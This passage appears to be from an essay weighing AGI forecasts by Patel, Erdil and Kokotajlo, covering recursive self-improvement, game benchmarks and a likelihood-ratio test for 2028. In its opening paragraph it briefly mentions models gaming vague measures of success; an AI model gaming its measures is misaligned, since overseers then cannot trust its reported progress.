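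Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He added that methods invented for one task often help with others, as happened with the transformer, which was first used for translation. History supports this second point, which makes it the stronger one. But METR found in November that models designed poor AI tests, which suggests that people may still have to supply the measures. Patel is also extrapolating from the field that suits AI best on all four features.

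Erdil doubts that AI can speed up its own development so much without more chips or new data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave such a feedback loop a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview, he and Tamay Besiroglu used the Industrial Revolution as their model. It needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower, and they expected smart AI to be one part of a similar transition. Full automation is a more distant milestone than matching the best experts, so the gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates how much Erdil and Patel disagree about AI's abilities.

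Their near-term expectations differ less. Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online game store Steam, and that robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Patel thinks the speed at which AI masters an unfamiliar game is a good measure of general progress. Success at games in 2027 would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

A better test comes at the end of 2028. In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, someone who trusts them equally today should favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to one if it happens, and Erdil by 1.6 to one if it doesn't.
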